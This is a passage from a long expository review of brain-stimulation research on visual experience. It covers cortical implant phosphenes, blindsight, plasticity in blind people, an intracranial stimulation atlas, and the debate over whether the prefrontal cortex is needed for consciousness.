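Fine and Boynton call their model a "virtual patient" because it predicts what a person would see with an implant that nobody has yet received. Its predictions correlated with patients' thresholds, brightness ratings and drawings, published since the 1970s, at 0.77 to 0.88. However, they had fitted some of its timing and brightness settings to patients' responses, and they adjusted its sensitivity to current between datasets. The agreement on brightness is therefore weaker evidence for the model than the agreement on how the size of percepts increases towards the periphery, which the model predicts mostly from measurements in monkeys.

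The model predicts that shrinking an electrode stops making phosphenes smaller once the patch of active cortex is less than about half a millimetre in radius, because receptive fields then set the phosphene's size. Very small electrodes may even make phosphenes harder to interpret. Neurons with similar preferred angles lie close together in V1, so a tiny electrode may excite only neurons that prefer similar angles and produce an elongated or complicated shape. Fine and Boynton cite informal reports from users of very small electrodes who saw "amoeba" shapes and crosses about half a degree wide, with dark regions inside.

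The model predicts that packing electrodes densely into the part of V1 that represents the centre of gaze will not produce sharp vision, despite the large amount of cortex there. From 20 degrees to 1 degree from the centre, the amount of cortex per degree grows about fourteenfold, from 0.7 to 10 millimetres, but receptive fields shrink only about sevenfold. Densely packed electrodes near the centre therefore produce phosphenes that overlap almost completely. Fine and Boynton propose spacing electrodes so that the centres of neighbouring phosphenes are one standard deviation apart. If a phosphene is as wide as the receptive fields, that means placing electrodes about 2.4 millimetres apart at 1 degree and 1.3 millimetres apart at 20 degrees.

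They simulated three arrays with roughly similar numbers of electrodes. One spaced the electrodes evenly on the cortex, one spaced the phosphenes evenly across the visual field, and one followed their own rule. The third had the fewest electrodes but, in their judgement, gave the clearest image. Gómez's experience does not fit the prediction perfectly, since she could see separate dots from neighbouring electrodes much closer together than the rule recommends.

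The argument is about electrode density, so spreading more electrodes over more of V1 would still enlarge the area in which a person can see. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time are implanted* (2025), John Pezaris of Massachusetts General Hospital compares sight through one small array to looking through a narrow tube with blurry vision.

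Natural vision is much sharper than individual receptive fields would allow. People can detect that two line segments are out of alignment by less than a sixtieth of a degree because the brain interprets the pattern of activity across many neurons with different receptive fields. Fine and Boynton estimate that an implant would have to stimulate hundreds or thousands of neurons, each in the appropriate way, to produce the experience of a single sharp point, which present electrodes cannot do in any number.

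The model also provides evidence about why letters are illegible when all the electrodes are active at once. Its simulated letters had the same problem and were legible when the electrodes were activated in turn, even though the model contains no interactions between electrodes. Fine and Boynton infer that the main problem may be the brain's failure to group the phosphenes into one object, rather than merging. If they are right, the difference between seeing a few blobs and seeing a letter arises at least partly after the stage the model covers.

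That stage is V1, where the model ends. The model converts activity there directly into an image and leaves out the rest of the brain. Its success shows that V1 activity contains enough information to predict what a simple phosphene looks like. But a good model of the retina might also predict what people with retinal implants see, so the V1 model's success doesn't show that the image a person sees is in V1.

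### Recording the response to stimulation

A stimulation setting controls the electrode's output, but neurons may respond differently to the same setting each time. To find out whether their response matters for what a person sees, researchers have to record it in someone who can describe the percept.

Neuroscience News' *AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings “Two-Way” Artificial Vision Closer to Reality* describes a 2025 study of two more blind CORTIVIS volunteers by Fabrizio Grani and colleagues at Miguel Hernández University in Spain. Surgeons inserted a 4-millimetre-wide array of 100 electrodes into each volunteer's visual cortex. The team sent current through some electrodes and recorded the activity of nearby neurons while the volunteers reported what they saw.

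In both people, nearby neurons were more active when the person reported a phosphene than when they reported nothing. The team could predict from these recordings whether a stimulus would be visible. Xing Chen, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Science Media Centre Spain that one volunteer also rated phosphenes as brighter when the pulses came faster or the train lasted longer, and that neural activity tracked these ratings. Two trains of pulses had to be about 300 milliseconds apart for either volunteer to see two phosphenes instead of one. The recordings also differed depending on whether the volunteer reported one or two.

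Such measurements are difficult because the stimulating current is much stronger than the signals from neurons and obscures them. The researchers have to remove this interference before they can analyse the response. With only two volunteers, it is also hard to know how much the relationship varies between people.

Another study, published in *Neuron* in August 2026, used such recordings to choose the stimulation. Michael Beyeler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, supervised it with colleagues in Zurich and Spain. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026) describes the participant, a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight after a traumatic brain injury. He had a 96-channel array in his visual cortex for six months.

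The team trained a deep neural network to predict how his cortex would respond to stimulation, given the stimulation settings and the activity in his cortex just before the current began. They then chose a target response and used the network to search for the stimulation most likely to produce it. *Deep Learning–Based Control of Electrically Evoked Activity in Human Visual Cortex*, the preprint of the study, describes two ways of doing this. A second network proposed settings quickly enough for real-time use, and a slower method improved the settings step by step to match the target more closely. Both came closer to the target activity than conventional methods did, used less current and produced more stable phosphenes.

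UC Santa Barbara's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* reports that the recorded activity predicted the shape, size, brightness and colour of the man's phosphenes better than the stimulation settings did. This must be partly because the brain is in a different state each time the same current reaches it. The recording reflects both the current and that state, whereas the settings describe only the current.

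This result makes it likely that current affects experience through the activity it evokes near the electrode. It doesn't show where the experience arises, partly because the recordings continue after the current stops. By then, V2 and other areas may have sent signals back to V1, so some of the activity that predicts a phosphene might result from processing elsewhere. Alertness could also increase both the response in V1 and the chance that the person notices a phosphene. Steering the activity towards a chosen target is better evidence than observing it, because researchers then control the activity. But even if V1 only relays the signal to another area, steadier activity in V1 should still produce steadier experiences.

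### When monkeys miss the same stimulation

Recording farther along the visual pathway can show what happens to the signal after it leaves V1. In *The threshold for conscious report*, van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018) recorded from area V4 in two monkeys while stimulating V1. On half the trials, the researchers sent five pulses into V1, spaced 5 milliseconds apart. The monkeys had to wait 480 milliseconds and then look at the place where a phosphene had appeared, or at a grey circle to report that there had been none. The V4 electrodes recorded neurons whose receptive fields overlapped those of the stimulated neurons. The team studied 84 of these pairs of V1 and V4 sites.

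At any given strength, the monkeys noticed the current on some trials and missed it on others, and V4 responded more strongly when they noticed it. With weak currents, which the monkeys noticed less than 40 per cent of the time, V4 activity on missed trials was only 16 per cent of its level on noticed ones, so the signal had mostly disappeared before or at V4. With strong currents, which they noticed more than 80 per cent of the time, the figure was 83 per cent.

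Most of the signal from a strong current therefore reached V4 even when a monkey reported nothing. V4 was more active when the monkeys missed a strong current than when they noticed a weak one, so the strength of the V4 response alone did not determine what they reported.

This comparison has weaknesses. A monkey that misses an obvious phosphene may have seen it and then lost concentration or made a careless eye movement. When the current is very weak, some correct responses may be lucky guesses. Van Vugt and colleagues also held the current constant, but that did not guarantee constant activity in V1. The recordings from blind volunteers show that neurons close to the electrode can respond more strongly when a person sees a phosphene, so some of the variation that reached V4 may have begun in V1.

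To find out what happens beyond V4, the team used faint dots on a screen instead of current. They recorded from V1, V4 and part of the prefrontal cortex while the monkeys reported the dots in the same way. For the easiest dots, V4 activity on missed trials was again 83 per cent of its level on noticed trials, but in the prefrontal cortex the figure was 22 per cent. Reported dots produced strong prefrontal activity that lasted until the eye movement, while activity from missed dots quickly faded.

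Van Vugt and colleagues explain this with a computer model based on global neuronal workspace theory. In the model, a signal has to reach the frontal and parietal cortex strongly enough to trigger ignition, after which those areas keep each other active. Weak signals die out early, and stronger ones sometimes reach the front of the brain without triggering ignition. The model reproduces the monkeys' results well, including their occasional reports of a dot when there was none. In the model, these false reports occur when chance fluctuations cross the ignition threshold.

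The team did not record from the prefrontal cortex while stimulating V1, so applying this explanation to phosphenes relies on the similarity between the two tasks. The prefrontal neurons they recorded also help plan eye movements, which the monkeys used to give their answers. Van Vugt and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not separate the areas needed for experience from those needed to report it.

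The monkey also had to remember the phosphene for almost half a second before answering, so lasting prefrontal activity could be the memory. Advocates of recurrent processing theory could argue that the animal briefly saw some of the missed phosphenes but did not retain them, or that it saw nothing on those trials because V4 sent too little back to V1. Neither explanation would require the prefrontal cortex to take part in the experience.

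### Whether V1 does more than pass the signal on

Strong evidence shows that V1 influences what people see. The location of the active neurons in V1 determines where a phosphene appears, and the extent and strength of their activity help determine its size and brightness. In blind volunteers, recordings from these neurons predict the phosphene better than the stimulation current does.

As with the retinotopic map, however, these findings would also hold if V1 only prepared signals for a later area. In the monkey experiments, activity could leave V1 and reach V4 without leading to a report, so something beyond the initial response in V1 matters, at least for reporting a phosphene.

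Stimulating V2 does not settle the matter either. Beauchamp and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no difference in kind between phosphenes from V1 and those from V2. This would make sense if both areas fed a later area where the experience arises. But V2 also sends signals back to V1, so current in V2 may produce a phosphene by activating V1, or by starting a loop of activity between the two.

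## Stimulation when the visual cortex is damaged or has never processed sight

Some people have lost V1 but still have most of their later visual areas. If stimulating those areas makes them see light, the experience cannot depend on signals returning to V1. Other people have an intact V1 that has never received signals from working eyes. Stimulating it can show whether V1 needs past visual input to produce visual experience.

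Researchers have tried stimulation in both cases using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which delivers magnetic pulses from a coil held against the scalp. TMS is much less precise than an implanted electrode. Silvanto (2015), in *Why is “blindsight” blind?*, puts its resolution at about a centimetre.

### Blindsight and the case for V1

A person who loses V1 in one hemisphere goes blind in the opposite half of the visual field, a condition called hemianopia. Some of these people have blindsight and can point to objects they say they cannot see. Mazzi, Savazzi and Silvanto (2017), in *On the “blindness” of blindsight*, distinguish two types. In type 1, the person performs above chance but reports no awareness at all. In type 2, they feel that something happened, but it doesn't look like anything.

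Much of the evidence comes from one man, GY, who lost almost all of his left V1 in a traffic accident when he was eight. He detects moving objects in his blind right half-field almost perfectly. Some papers reported that he consciously saw them, and he used the word "see" himself. But in a 1997 interview he said, "you don't actually ever sense anything or see anything". When Cowey, Alexander and Ellison asked him about this contradiction again in *Modulation of cortical excitability can speed up blindsight but not improve it*, he agreed that he said "see" because he knew the targets were visual, much as people without eyes use the word.

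Silvanto explains why blindsight seemed to give V1 a special role. Later visual areas still respond to objects in the blind field, and TMS over these areas makes the person's guesses worse, so they contribute to the guesses. If they can do this without producing any experience, V1 must supply something they lack. Recurrent processing theory suggested that this might be the feedback from later areas to V1.

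Experiments on sighted people seemed to support this. In one that Silvanto describes, researchers gave a pulse over the motion area V5 that was too weak to cause a phosphene. If they followed it 10 to 50 milliseconds later with a strong pulse over V1, people saw a phosphene with the motion and shape typical of V5. The level of activity in V1 apparently determined whether people saw what V5 had processed. However, in another experiment, late pulses over V1 also made people worse at guessing the direction of movement they said they had not seen. Feedback to V1 may therefore help with both conscious and unconscious visual processing.

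It is also uncertain whether blindsight is entirely unconscious. A stroke destroyed the left V1 of a woman known as SL. When researchers asked her only whether she had seen something, she showed type 1 blindsight for colour, contrast, orientation and motion. When they gave her a four-point scale from no experience to clear experience, she reported at least a little experience whenever she detected anything, and the blindsight disappeared. With only two choices, she may have been answering "no" to faint glimpses. In *Is the primary visual cortex necessary for blindsight-like behavior*, Railo and Hurme (2021) suggest that blindsight in patients may be conscious vision that survived the damage or partly recovered from it. This explanation fits SL better than GY, who has had decades of practice at describing his blind field and still says that nothing in it looks like anything to him.

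If later areas respond only weakly without V1, that alone might explain the missing experience. Silvanto prefers a related account, in which losing V1 stops distant areas from synchronising their activity. A single area could still hold enough information for a correct guess, but the rest of the brain could not use that information. On either account, V1 keeps the later areas working properly but need not be where visual experience arises.

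### Phosphenes in a blind half-field

Stimulating the later areas directly can get around their weak input. Cowey and Walsh (2000), in *Magnetically induced phosphenes in sighted, blind and blindsighted observers*, tried this with GY. Pulses over V5 in his intact right hemisphere made him see moving phosphenes, as they do in sighted people, but pulses over V5 on the damaged side never did. A person whose retinas no longer worked saw phosphenes readily, so blindness alone could not explain GY's result. The result supported the view that V1 is necessary, provided that the pulses excited GY's left V5 as strongly as they would have in a healthy brain, which Silvanto doubts.

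Seven years later, Silvanto, Cowey and colleagues stimulated V5 in both of GY's hemispheres at nearly the same time (*Making the blindsighted see*, 2007). He saw phosphenes in both halves of his visual field, at roughly mirror-image positions. They believed this was his first visual experience in the blind half. *Inducing conscious perception of colour in blindsight* (Silvanto, Cowey and Walsh, 2008) extended the work to colour. GY first looked at a red screen, which makes neurons that respond to red less active. According to Cell Press' *Seeing Color In 'Blindsight'*, TMS has a stronger effect on less active neurons, and GY saw red in his blind field when the team then stimulated both hemispheres.

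GY therefore does not need his left V1 to see phosphenes, but he does seem to need his right hemisphere, where V1 is intact. Cowey and colleagues add that the phosphenes in his blind field always appeared close to the vertical midline of his view. Both hemispheres represent a strip around that line, so the intact hemisphere could have produced these phosphenes on its own. Brain scans also show unusually strong connections between GY's left V5 and his right hemisphere, which may have developed because he was injured as a child.

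The same group also passed a weak steady current through the scalp over GY's left V5 while showing him a bright moving grating. He detected the grating on all 600 trials in which it appeared but never reported a visual experience.

People with hemianopia can sometimes see in their blind field without any brain stimulation. When a simple, symmetrical figure straddles the midline, some see all of it, including the part in their blind field. Some also see a complete after-image of a pattern when they had noticed only half of the pattern itself. Mazzi, Savazzi and Silvanto regard these as the most convincing cases of experience in the blind field, because brain scans have confirmed the damage in some of the patients and nobody doubts that the patients are describing ordinary seeing. In these cases too, the intact hemisphere has to receive part of the image.

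#### Phosphenes from the parietal cortex

TMS of the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal cortex well beyond the early visual areas, can also produce phosphenes. Each neuron there responds to a larger part of the visual field than neurons in V1 to V3 do. If the stimulated neurons themselves determined the experience, parietal phosphenes should look different from occipital ones.

*Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation* (Fried, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues, 2011) compared phosphenes from the two sites in sighted adults. Nine people looked at one of three points on a screen and traced each phosphene with a laser pointer. Phosphenes from both sites moved with the person's gaze and showed no reliable difference in size, shape or position, but participants tended to describe the parietal ones as less vivid and less sharply bounded.

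In a second experiment with 20 people, the team gave one pulse a second for 15 minutes at one of the sites, which temporarily makes the cortex there less excitable. Afterwards, the pulse strength needed to produce phosphenes rose at that site but not at the other, so neither site depended on the other to produce them. Fried and colleagues concluded that each site passes its activity to a third area, where the experience arises, and that this area is most likely V1. The part of V1 that matches the phosphenes' position probably lies in a fold on the inner surface of the hemisphere, out of the coil's reach, so they think their occipital pulses mainly affected V2 and V3.

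The experiment is stronger evidence for a shared later stage than for V1 being that stage, because any area that receives signals from both sites would fit the results. Fried and colleagues chose V1 largely because people with V1 damage lack visual experience and because of earlier TMS work, including the work on GY, so their conclusion cannot be independent evidence that V1 is necessary. The similarity between the phosphenes is also uncertain. Occipital phosphenes were on average almost 50% larger than parietal ones, and nine people are too few to show that such a difference is due to chance.

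If V1 were the shared source of phosphenes, parietal stimulation should produce none in a hemisphere without V1. Mazzi, Mancini and Savazzi (2014), in *Can IPS reach Visual awareness without V1?*, tested this in two people with hemianopia whose V1 had been completely destroyed on one side. Both saw phosphenes when the researchers stimulated the parietal cortex on the damaged side. They could draw the phosphenes, place them within the blind field and rate their brightness and vividness much as healthy people did. Stronger pulses made phosphenes more likely, following a curve like that of healthy participants, which would be unlikely if the two were guessing or trying to please the researchers.

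One of the two was SL. Mazzi and Savazzi (2019), in *The Glamor of Old-Style Single-Case Studies in the Neuroimaging Era*, report that strong pulses over her damaged occipital cortex produced no phosphenes and that scans found no activity in her left V1, so surviving fragments of V1 are unlikely to explain the phosphenes she did see. Scalp recordings linked those phosphenes to early activity in the parietal cortex itself, although such recordings locate activity only roughly. A third patient, AM, who had lost the upper part of his visual field, gave similar results.

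The 2014 experiment also included healthy people, and its findings conflict with those of Fried and colleagues. Parietal phosphenes varied greatly in size and, unlike occipital ones, did not switch sides within the visual field. The two teams may have stimulated slightly different places, since Fried's team used landmarks on the skull to position the coil.

Results from these patients are good evidence against the claim that a person can see a phosphene only if V1 is active at the matching point of its map. They don't rule out the weaker claim that some part of V1 must be working, because all the patients still had part of V1 and activity can cross between the hemispheres. The same experiment on someone who had lost V1 on both sides would be more decisive. Mazzi and Savazzi infer that feedback to V1 is not part of the neural correlate of seeing, but accept that loops between other visual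 areas could be. They also count the results in favour of a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, which goes further than the evidence because activity that starts in the parietal cortex can also reach the front of the brain.

### When cortex receives a new kind of input

A stroke can destroy part of the visual cortex. Blindness from birth leaves it in place but deprives it of signals from the eyes, and other senses then make use of it. *A thalamocortical pathway for fast rerouting of tactile information to occipital cortex* reports that a touch can activate the occipital cortex within 35 milliseconds in people born blind, but not in blindfolded sighted people. It attributes this response to a direct route from the thalamus.

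In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), the philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë ask what activity in rewired cortex feels like. They distinguish cortical dominance, in which the cortex keeps producing its original kind of experience, from cortical deference, in which it produces the kind that belongs to its new input.

Phantom limbs are their main example of dominance. The area of cortex that registers touch on the arm lies next to the area for the face. After an arm is amputated, signals from the face can spread into the arm's former area. A touch on the cheek may then feel like a touch on both the cheek and the missing arm.

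Deference is harder to demonstrate. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the parts of the brain that normally handle sound. The auditory cortex developed a map of the visual field and cells tuned to the angle of edges. When a light appeared where only the rewired cortex could register it, the ferrets responded as they had been trained to respond to lights, not sounds. The auditory cortex was clearly processing vision, but a ferret cannot report whether it experienced the light as a sight or a sound.

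Dominance would suggest that an area's place in the brain, including its own circuits and its connections to other areas, determines what kind of experience its activity produces. Deference would suggest that the source of the signals, or what the person does with them, also matters. Neither outcome shows whether the experience arises in the rewired area. An area could appear dominant if it merely passed signals to the same destination as before. In a case of deference, the experience could still arise in the same patch of cortex, now working differently. Hurley and Noë make this last point, and they do not take deference to show that experience depends on anything besides the brain's activity.

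### Touch from the visual cortex

Blind people's visual cortex is active while they read Braille, and they can describe what they feel. Hurley and Noë cite an experiment in which researchers applied TMS to the occipital cortex of people blind from an early age while they read Braille. The readers made mistakes and reported missing dots, extra dots, or dots that made no sense. The same stimulation did not affect touch in sighted people.

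This shows that the cortex contributes to reading by touch, but the pulses were disturbing a sensation that had already begun at the fingers. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006) produced a sensation without stimulating the tongue, in blind people trained to use a tongue display, which turns images into patterns of mild electrical stimulation on the tongue. These people felt touch on the tongue when the team stimulated their occipital cortex, and the location of the touch depended on where the pulse was applied. Sighted people who had learned the task equally well while blindfolded felt no such touch.

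Some early-blind Braille readers have felt touch in their fingers during occipital TMS, though others have not. In those who did, different parts of the cortex corresponded to different fingers. People who read Braille for more hours a day, and read it faster, tended to have more sites that produced the sensation. Blindfolded sighted people reported only phosphenes when the same region was stimulated.

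These results are the best evidence for deference in humans. However, the pulse could activate a pathway back to the cortex that normally registers touch, so the results don't show that the experience of touch arises in the visual cortex. Blind people who read a great deal of Braille might just have a stronger pathway. Researchers could test this by suppressing the touch cortex with TMS and checking whether occipital pulses still produce a sensation in the fingers. If they did, the case that the experience arises in the visual cortex would be much stronger.

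Other evidence shows that the occipital cortex contributes to perception and cognition in blind people, whether or not it is a site of experience. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes a blind woman, an expert Braille reader, who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her occipital cortex on both sides. TMS there also impairs early-blind people's ability to locate sounds and remember words, and Amedi, Floel and colleagues, in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the occipital pole interferes with verbal processing*, found that it made blind people worse at producing verbs. Producing verbs has no obvious sensory quality, so it is too simple to say that this cortex "takes on the experience of its new input".

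In at least one study, however, touch produced visual experiences, which looks like dominance. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training* reports on 18 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people who spent three months learning to recognise shapes through a device that stimulated their skin. Seven of the blind participants said, without being asked, that they saw flashes of light that matched the touches. Scalp recordings showed occipital activity in those seven and in none of the other blind participants. The result would be most surprising if any of the seven had been blind from birth, since people who once saw may keep the ability to see phosphenes for decades.

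Age at the onset of blindness probably explains some of the difference. Hurley and Noë discuss a group of four people blind from birth and four who had lost their sight at an average age of eight and a half. Reading Braille activated V1 in all of them. In people who had gone blind at 14 or 15, it did not activate the visual cortex, and TMS there did not disturb their reading. But age at onset doesn't explain why early rewiring should change the kind of experience.

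Hurley and Noë's own explanation is that each sense has its own pattern of dependence on movement. An object looks larger as a person approaches it and disappears from view when another object blocks it, but touch follows neither rule. They propose that cortex defers when a person learns to use a new pattern. Their preferred example is a device from the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita that turned a camera's image into vibrations on a blind person's back or thigh. After practice, sometimes only minutes of it, users perceived objects at a distance in front of them, but only if they controlled the camera themselves. The vibrations still reached the touch cortex by the usual route, so the change cannot have come from new wiring between the skin and the brain. It is disputable whether users were seeing or making unusually skilful use of touch, and Hurley and Noë claim only that the experience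 was at least like vision.

### Whether an implant could give sight to someone who has never seen

Elon Musk has claimed that Neuralink's Blindsight implant will give sight to people who have never seen. Existing evidence does not rule this out, but it gives little support to the idea that electrically stimulating the visual cortex would be enough.

Among the blind people who saw phosphenes from cortical implants, all those whose histories are known had once been able to see. In people blind from an early age, TMS over the visual cortex has sometimes produced sensations of touch instead. People with Leber congenital amaurosis, an inherited disease that severely impairs sight from infancy, experience phosphenes, and *fMRI of Retina-Originated Phosphenes Experienced by Patients with Leber Congenital Amaurosis* traces these to the retina. However, many of them can perceive some light, so they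 are not clear examples of people who have never seen. A fine electrode in V1 might also evoke an experience that TMS cannot, but only a trial could show whether it does.

Hurley and Noë's theory is more favourable to Musk than the stimulation results. If it is correct, a person who learned how the signals changed as they moved a camera might gradually come to see, even if the first pulses felt like touches. But the theory gives no particular reason to put the electrodes in the visual cortex, since Bach-y-Rita's users got vision-like perception through the skin without surgery. An implant might still carry more detail.

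Someone who has been blind since birth may use their occipital cortex to read Braille, and TMS there can disrupt their reading during the stimulation. An implant that stimulated the same tissue all day might therefore interfere with an ability the person relies on.

Even a successful trial would be hard to interpret. A person who has never seen has no memory of light to compare a new sensation with, and might call it seeing because they know it comes from a camera, as GY did with targets he knew were visual. Researchers would need to ask how the sensation differs from touch and sound, whether it has a colour or brightness, and whether it seems to be out in space or on the body.

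## What electrodes evoke elsewhere in the brain

Much of what researchers know about stimulation outside the visual cortex comes from people with epilepsy, whose combined electrodes cover almost the whole cortex. Stimulating some regions changes what the patient experiences, but in others the patient notices nothing. Researchers disagree about what this lack of effect means, especially in the prefrontal cortex.

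### How a stimulation session runs

When drugs do not control a person's epilepsy, a surgeon may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures start. To find that tissue and learn what the areas around it do, doctors implant 100 to 200 electrode contacts, either on flat sheets on the brain's surface or along thin probes inserted into it. The contacts record the patient's brain activity in hospital, and the doctors can also send current through them.

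*Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain* (Fox and Parvizi, 2021) describes a typical session at Stanford University. A neurologist passes current between two neighbouring contacts for a second or two and asks the patient something like "Did you notice anything?" If the answer is no, the neurologist raises the current and tries again, up to a safety limit. Working through the contacts takes 45 to 90 minutes.

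A patient who expects something to happen might mistake an ordinary twinge or a passing thought for an effect of the stimulation. To check for this, the neurologist sometimes runs a sham trial, adjusting the same settings, pressing the same buttons and asking the same question without delivering any current. Fox and Parvizi counted 159 sham trials in 44 patients. Only 11 trials (7 per cent) led to a false report, and no patient made more than one. Some of these reports probably described after-effects of real stimulation. Two patients, for example, reported smells like those it had caused a moment earlier.

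So when patients say that something changed, it usually did. Sham trials cannot measure the opposite error, in which current changes an experience and the patient fails to notice or mention it. That error matters more for the prefrontal cortex, where most of the evidence is patients saying that nothing happened.

### An atlas of 1,537 sites

Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, combined ten years of these sessions into an atlas of 1,537 sites in 67 patients, leaving out sites with epileptic activity. They called a site responsive if the patient reported a change, and repeated the stimulation when time allowed to confirm the effect. They classed sites as silent when even strong current had no effect.

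Overall, 573 sites (37 per cent) were responsive. The team then sorted the sites into seven networks, which are groups of areas whose activity rises and falls together in brain scans of people at rest.

| Network | Main functions | Sites | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Touch and movement | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | Vision | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | Picking out important events | 210 | 50% |
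| Dorsal attention | Directing attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | Planning and control | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | Emotion and memory | 195 | 24% |
| Default | Memory, daydreaming, abstract thought | 419 | 21% |

In the visual network, 87 per cent of the effects were visual. One patient saw a blue and silver star, and another thought the television screen was vibrating. Effects in the default and limbic networks were rarer but more varied, and included emotions and memories. When the team divided the cortex more finely, into 17 networks, the share of responsive sites ranged from 16 per cent in the least responsive network to 67 per cent in one of the visual networks.

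Weak current does not explain the silent sites. Responsive sites needed 4.7 milliamps on average, while silent sites received an average of 6.5 milliamps without effect. The current needed to produce an effect also differed little between networks, and the small differences did not match the differences in response rate.

The percentages probably overstate how often current evokes an experience directly, because they include movements. If a pulse makes a finger twitch, the patient feels the finger move, and that feeling may depend on signals from the finger.

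Nearly half the sites in the visual network were silent too, and nobody concludes that half the visual cortex has no part in seeing. Fox and colleagues suspect that doctors, who limit the current for safety, use too little to get an effect every time. Silence at a single site is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part in experience. The large, consistent differences between regions are more informative, but they still need an explanation.

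### Distorted faces and artificial touch

Stimulating the fusiform face area can change how a face looks. One patient in the atlas told a member of staff, "You just turned into somebody else. Your face metamorphosed." To the patient, the staff member's nose seemed to sag to the left. Unlike phosphenes, such effects almost always alter something the patient is already looking at. At least with this kind of stimulation, the face area seems to contribute to a percept that other visual areas also help produce.

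Stimulation can also help identify which of the activity seen in recordings is needed for an experience. Seeing a face activates large areas on both sides of the brain. But Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, cite an experiment in which current distorted how faces looked only when it reached the face area on the right. Much of the other activity may therefore not be needed for seeing a face.

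Touch has its own map in a strip of cortex called the postcentral gyrus, and surgeons have known since at least the 1950s that electrical current there makes people feel touch. Engineers now use such stimulation to restore some feeling to people paralysed by spinal cord injuries, often as part of a brain-computer interface, which links brain activity to a computer and can let the person control a robotic arm. In 2024 Charles Greenspon and colleagues at the University of Chicago reported on three people with fine electrodes in the hand area of this map. Each electrode made the person feel a touch at a particular place on their hand, and that place stayed much the same for years. In 2025 Giacomo Valle and colleagues reported that activating several electrodes in patterns made participants feel edges and movement across the skin.

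These people feel a touch on the hand although nothing is touching it. Where a sensation seems to be therefore does not reliably indicate where in the nervous system it arises. Feeling a touch also does not require a signal from the skin, much as cortical phosphenes show that seeing light does not require a signal from the eye. It is as uncertain for the touch cortex as for V1 whether the experience arises there or in an area that receives signals from it.

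### The case against the prefrontal cortex

Stimulating the prefrontal cortex seldom evokes a reported experience, and Omri Raccah, Kieran Fox and the philosopher Ned Block have used this finding in an argument about theories of consciousness. Raccah and Fox worked on the atlas. Block has long argued that activity in sensory areas can be enough for seeing.

Higher-order theories and global neuronal workspace theory both give the prefrontal cortex a part in making what a person sees conscious. Raccah, Block and Fox (2021) argue in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* that, if so, disturbing it should disturb whatever the person is seeing at the time. A patient looking at the doctor's face might see it warp, fade or be replaced by something else.

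Stimulating the frontal pole or the lateral prefrontal cortex almost never changes what a patient experiences. Raccah and colleagues found no published report of any such change from stimulating the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. These theories emphasise the lateral prefrontal cortex most, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. There, Raccah and colleagues found five reports of effects other than movement, none covering more than three patients.

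One of those patients suddenly saw "a church, a castle, a big room". Another sensed a young man in the next room and could describe his clothes, but also compared the experience to an idea or thought. Patients whose electrodes were in similar places later reported thoughts without any image, such as a thought about a children's game whose name the patient could not recall. The earlier two patients may have had unusually vivid thoughts rather than visions.

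Only one case looks like a change in what the patient was already seeing. During stimulation low on the right side of the prefrontal cortex, the doctor's face seemed to become other faces, sometimes with glasses or a hat. But the patient had also seen faces while looking at the doctor's white coat, so these may have been hallucinations that happened to fall on a real face.

Damage to the prefrontal cortex supports the same conclusion. Boly and colleagues describe Patient A, a man who lost most of both frontal lobes to surgery. He later toured a neurological institute in a group that included two distinguished neurologists, and for over an hour neither noticed anything unusual. Boly and colleagues found little evidence that frontal damage removes a specific kind of experience, as damage farther back can. One of them, Giulio Tononi, originated integrated information theory, according to which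 conscious experience arises mainly in the back of the cortex.

### Replies in defence of the prefrontal cortex

#### Scattered coding

Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex tend to respond to similar things, so exciting them together roughly imitates a natural signal. Individual prefrontal neurons, by contrast, respond to mixtures of what a person sees, does and intends. Michel suggests in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex* that the contents of experience could be spread throughout the region in such mixtures. A stimulating electrode directly affects about 500,000 cells, according to an estimate used by Fox and colleagues. In the prefrontal cortex, exciting those cells together could produce a meaningless mixture of signals and only a small part of the relevant pattern.

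This is a good explanation of why current there does not make people see a particular new thing. It is less convincing about why current doesn't disturb what they already see, since noise can spoil a pattern without imitating one. Raccah and colleagues make this objection. Current elsewhere in the brain can stop a person speaking, so even a crude pulse can interrupt a complex ability. The reply holds only if the prefrontal pattern is so widely spread, or so redundant, that noise in one small part makes no noticeable difference, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

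Michel also argues that the prefrontal cortex may act like a light switch, determining whether a representation in the sensory cortex becomes conscious, rather than hold a copy of the scene. If so, applying current there should make things disappear rather than distort them. If only a small part of the scene vanished for a second, a patient lying in bed with no task might not notice.

Giving people a visual task during stimulation would be a better test, and researchers have tried this with magnetic pulses through the skull. In 2010 Rounis and colleagues reported that pulses over the lateral prefrontal cortex made people rate images as less visible, although they identified the images as accurately as before. Ordinary sessions might miss such a subtle effect. But Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) failed to reproduce the finding in the two experiments described in *Theta-burst transcranial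 magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*. Some members of the original team criticised the attempt, and Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) rejected the criticisms in *Response to Ruby et al*. The original result is therefore not a secure basis for either side's argument.

Other magnetic stimulation experiments have had more success. Michel cites several in which pulses over the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements and attention, made faint images easier to detect. In one of them, the pulse came 40 milliseconds before the image. This timing suggests that the pulse prepared the visual system to detect the image, perhaps by directing attention. If so, the frontal eye field's activity helped enable the experience but was not part of it.

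#### Compensation

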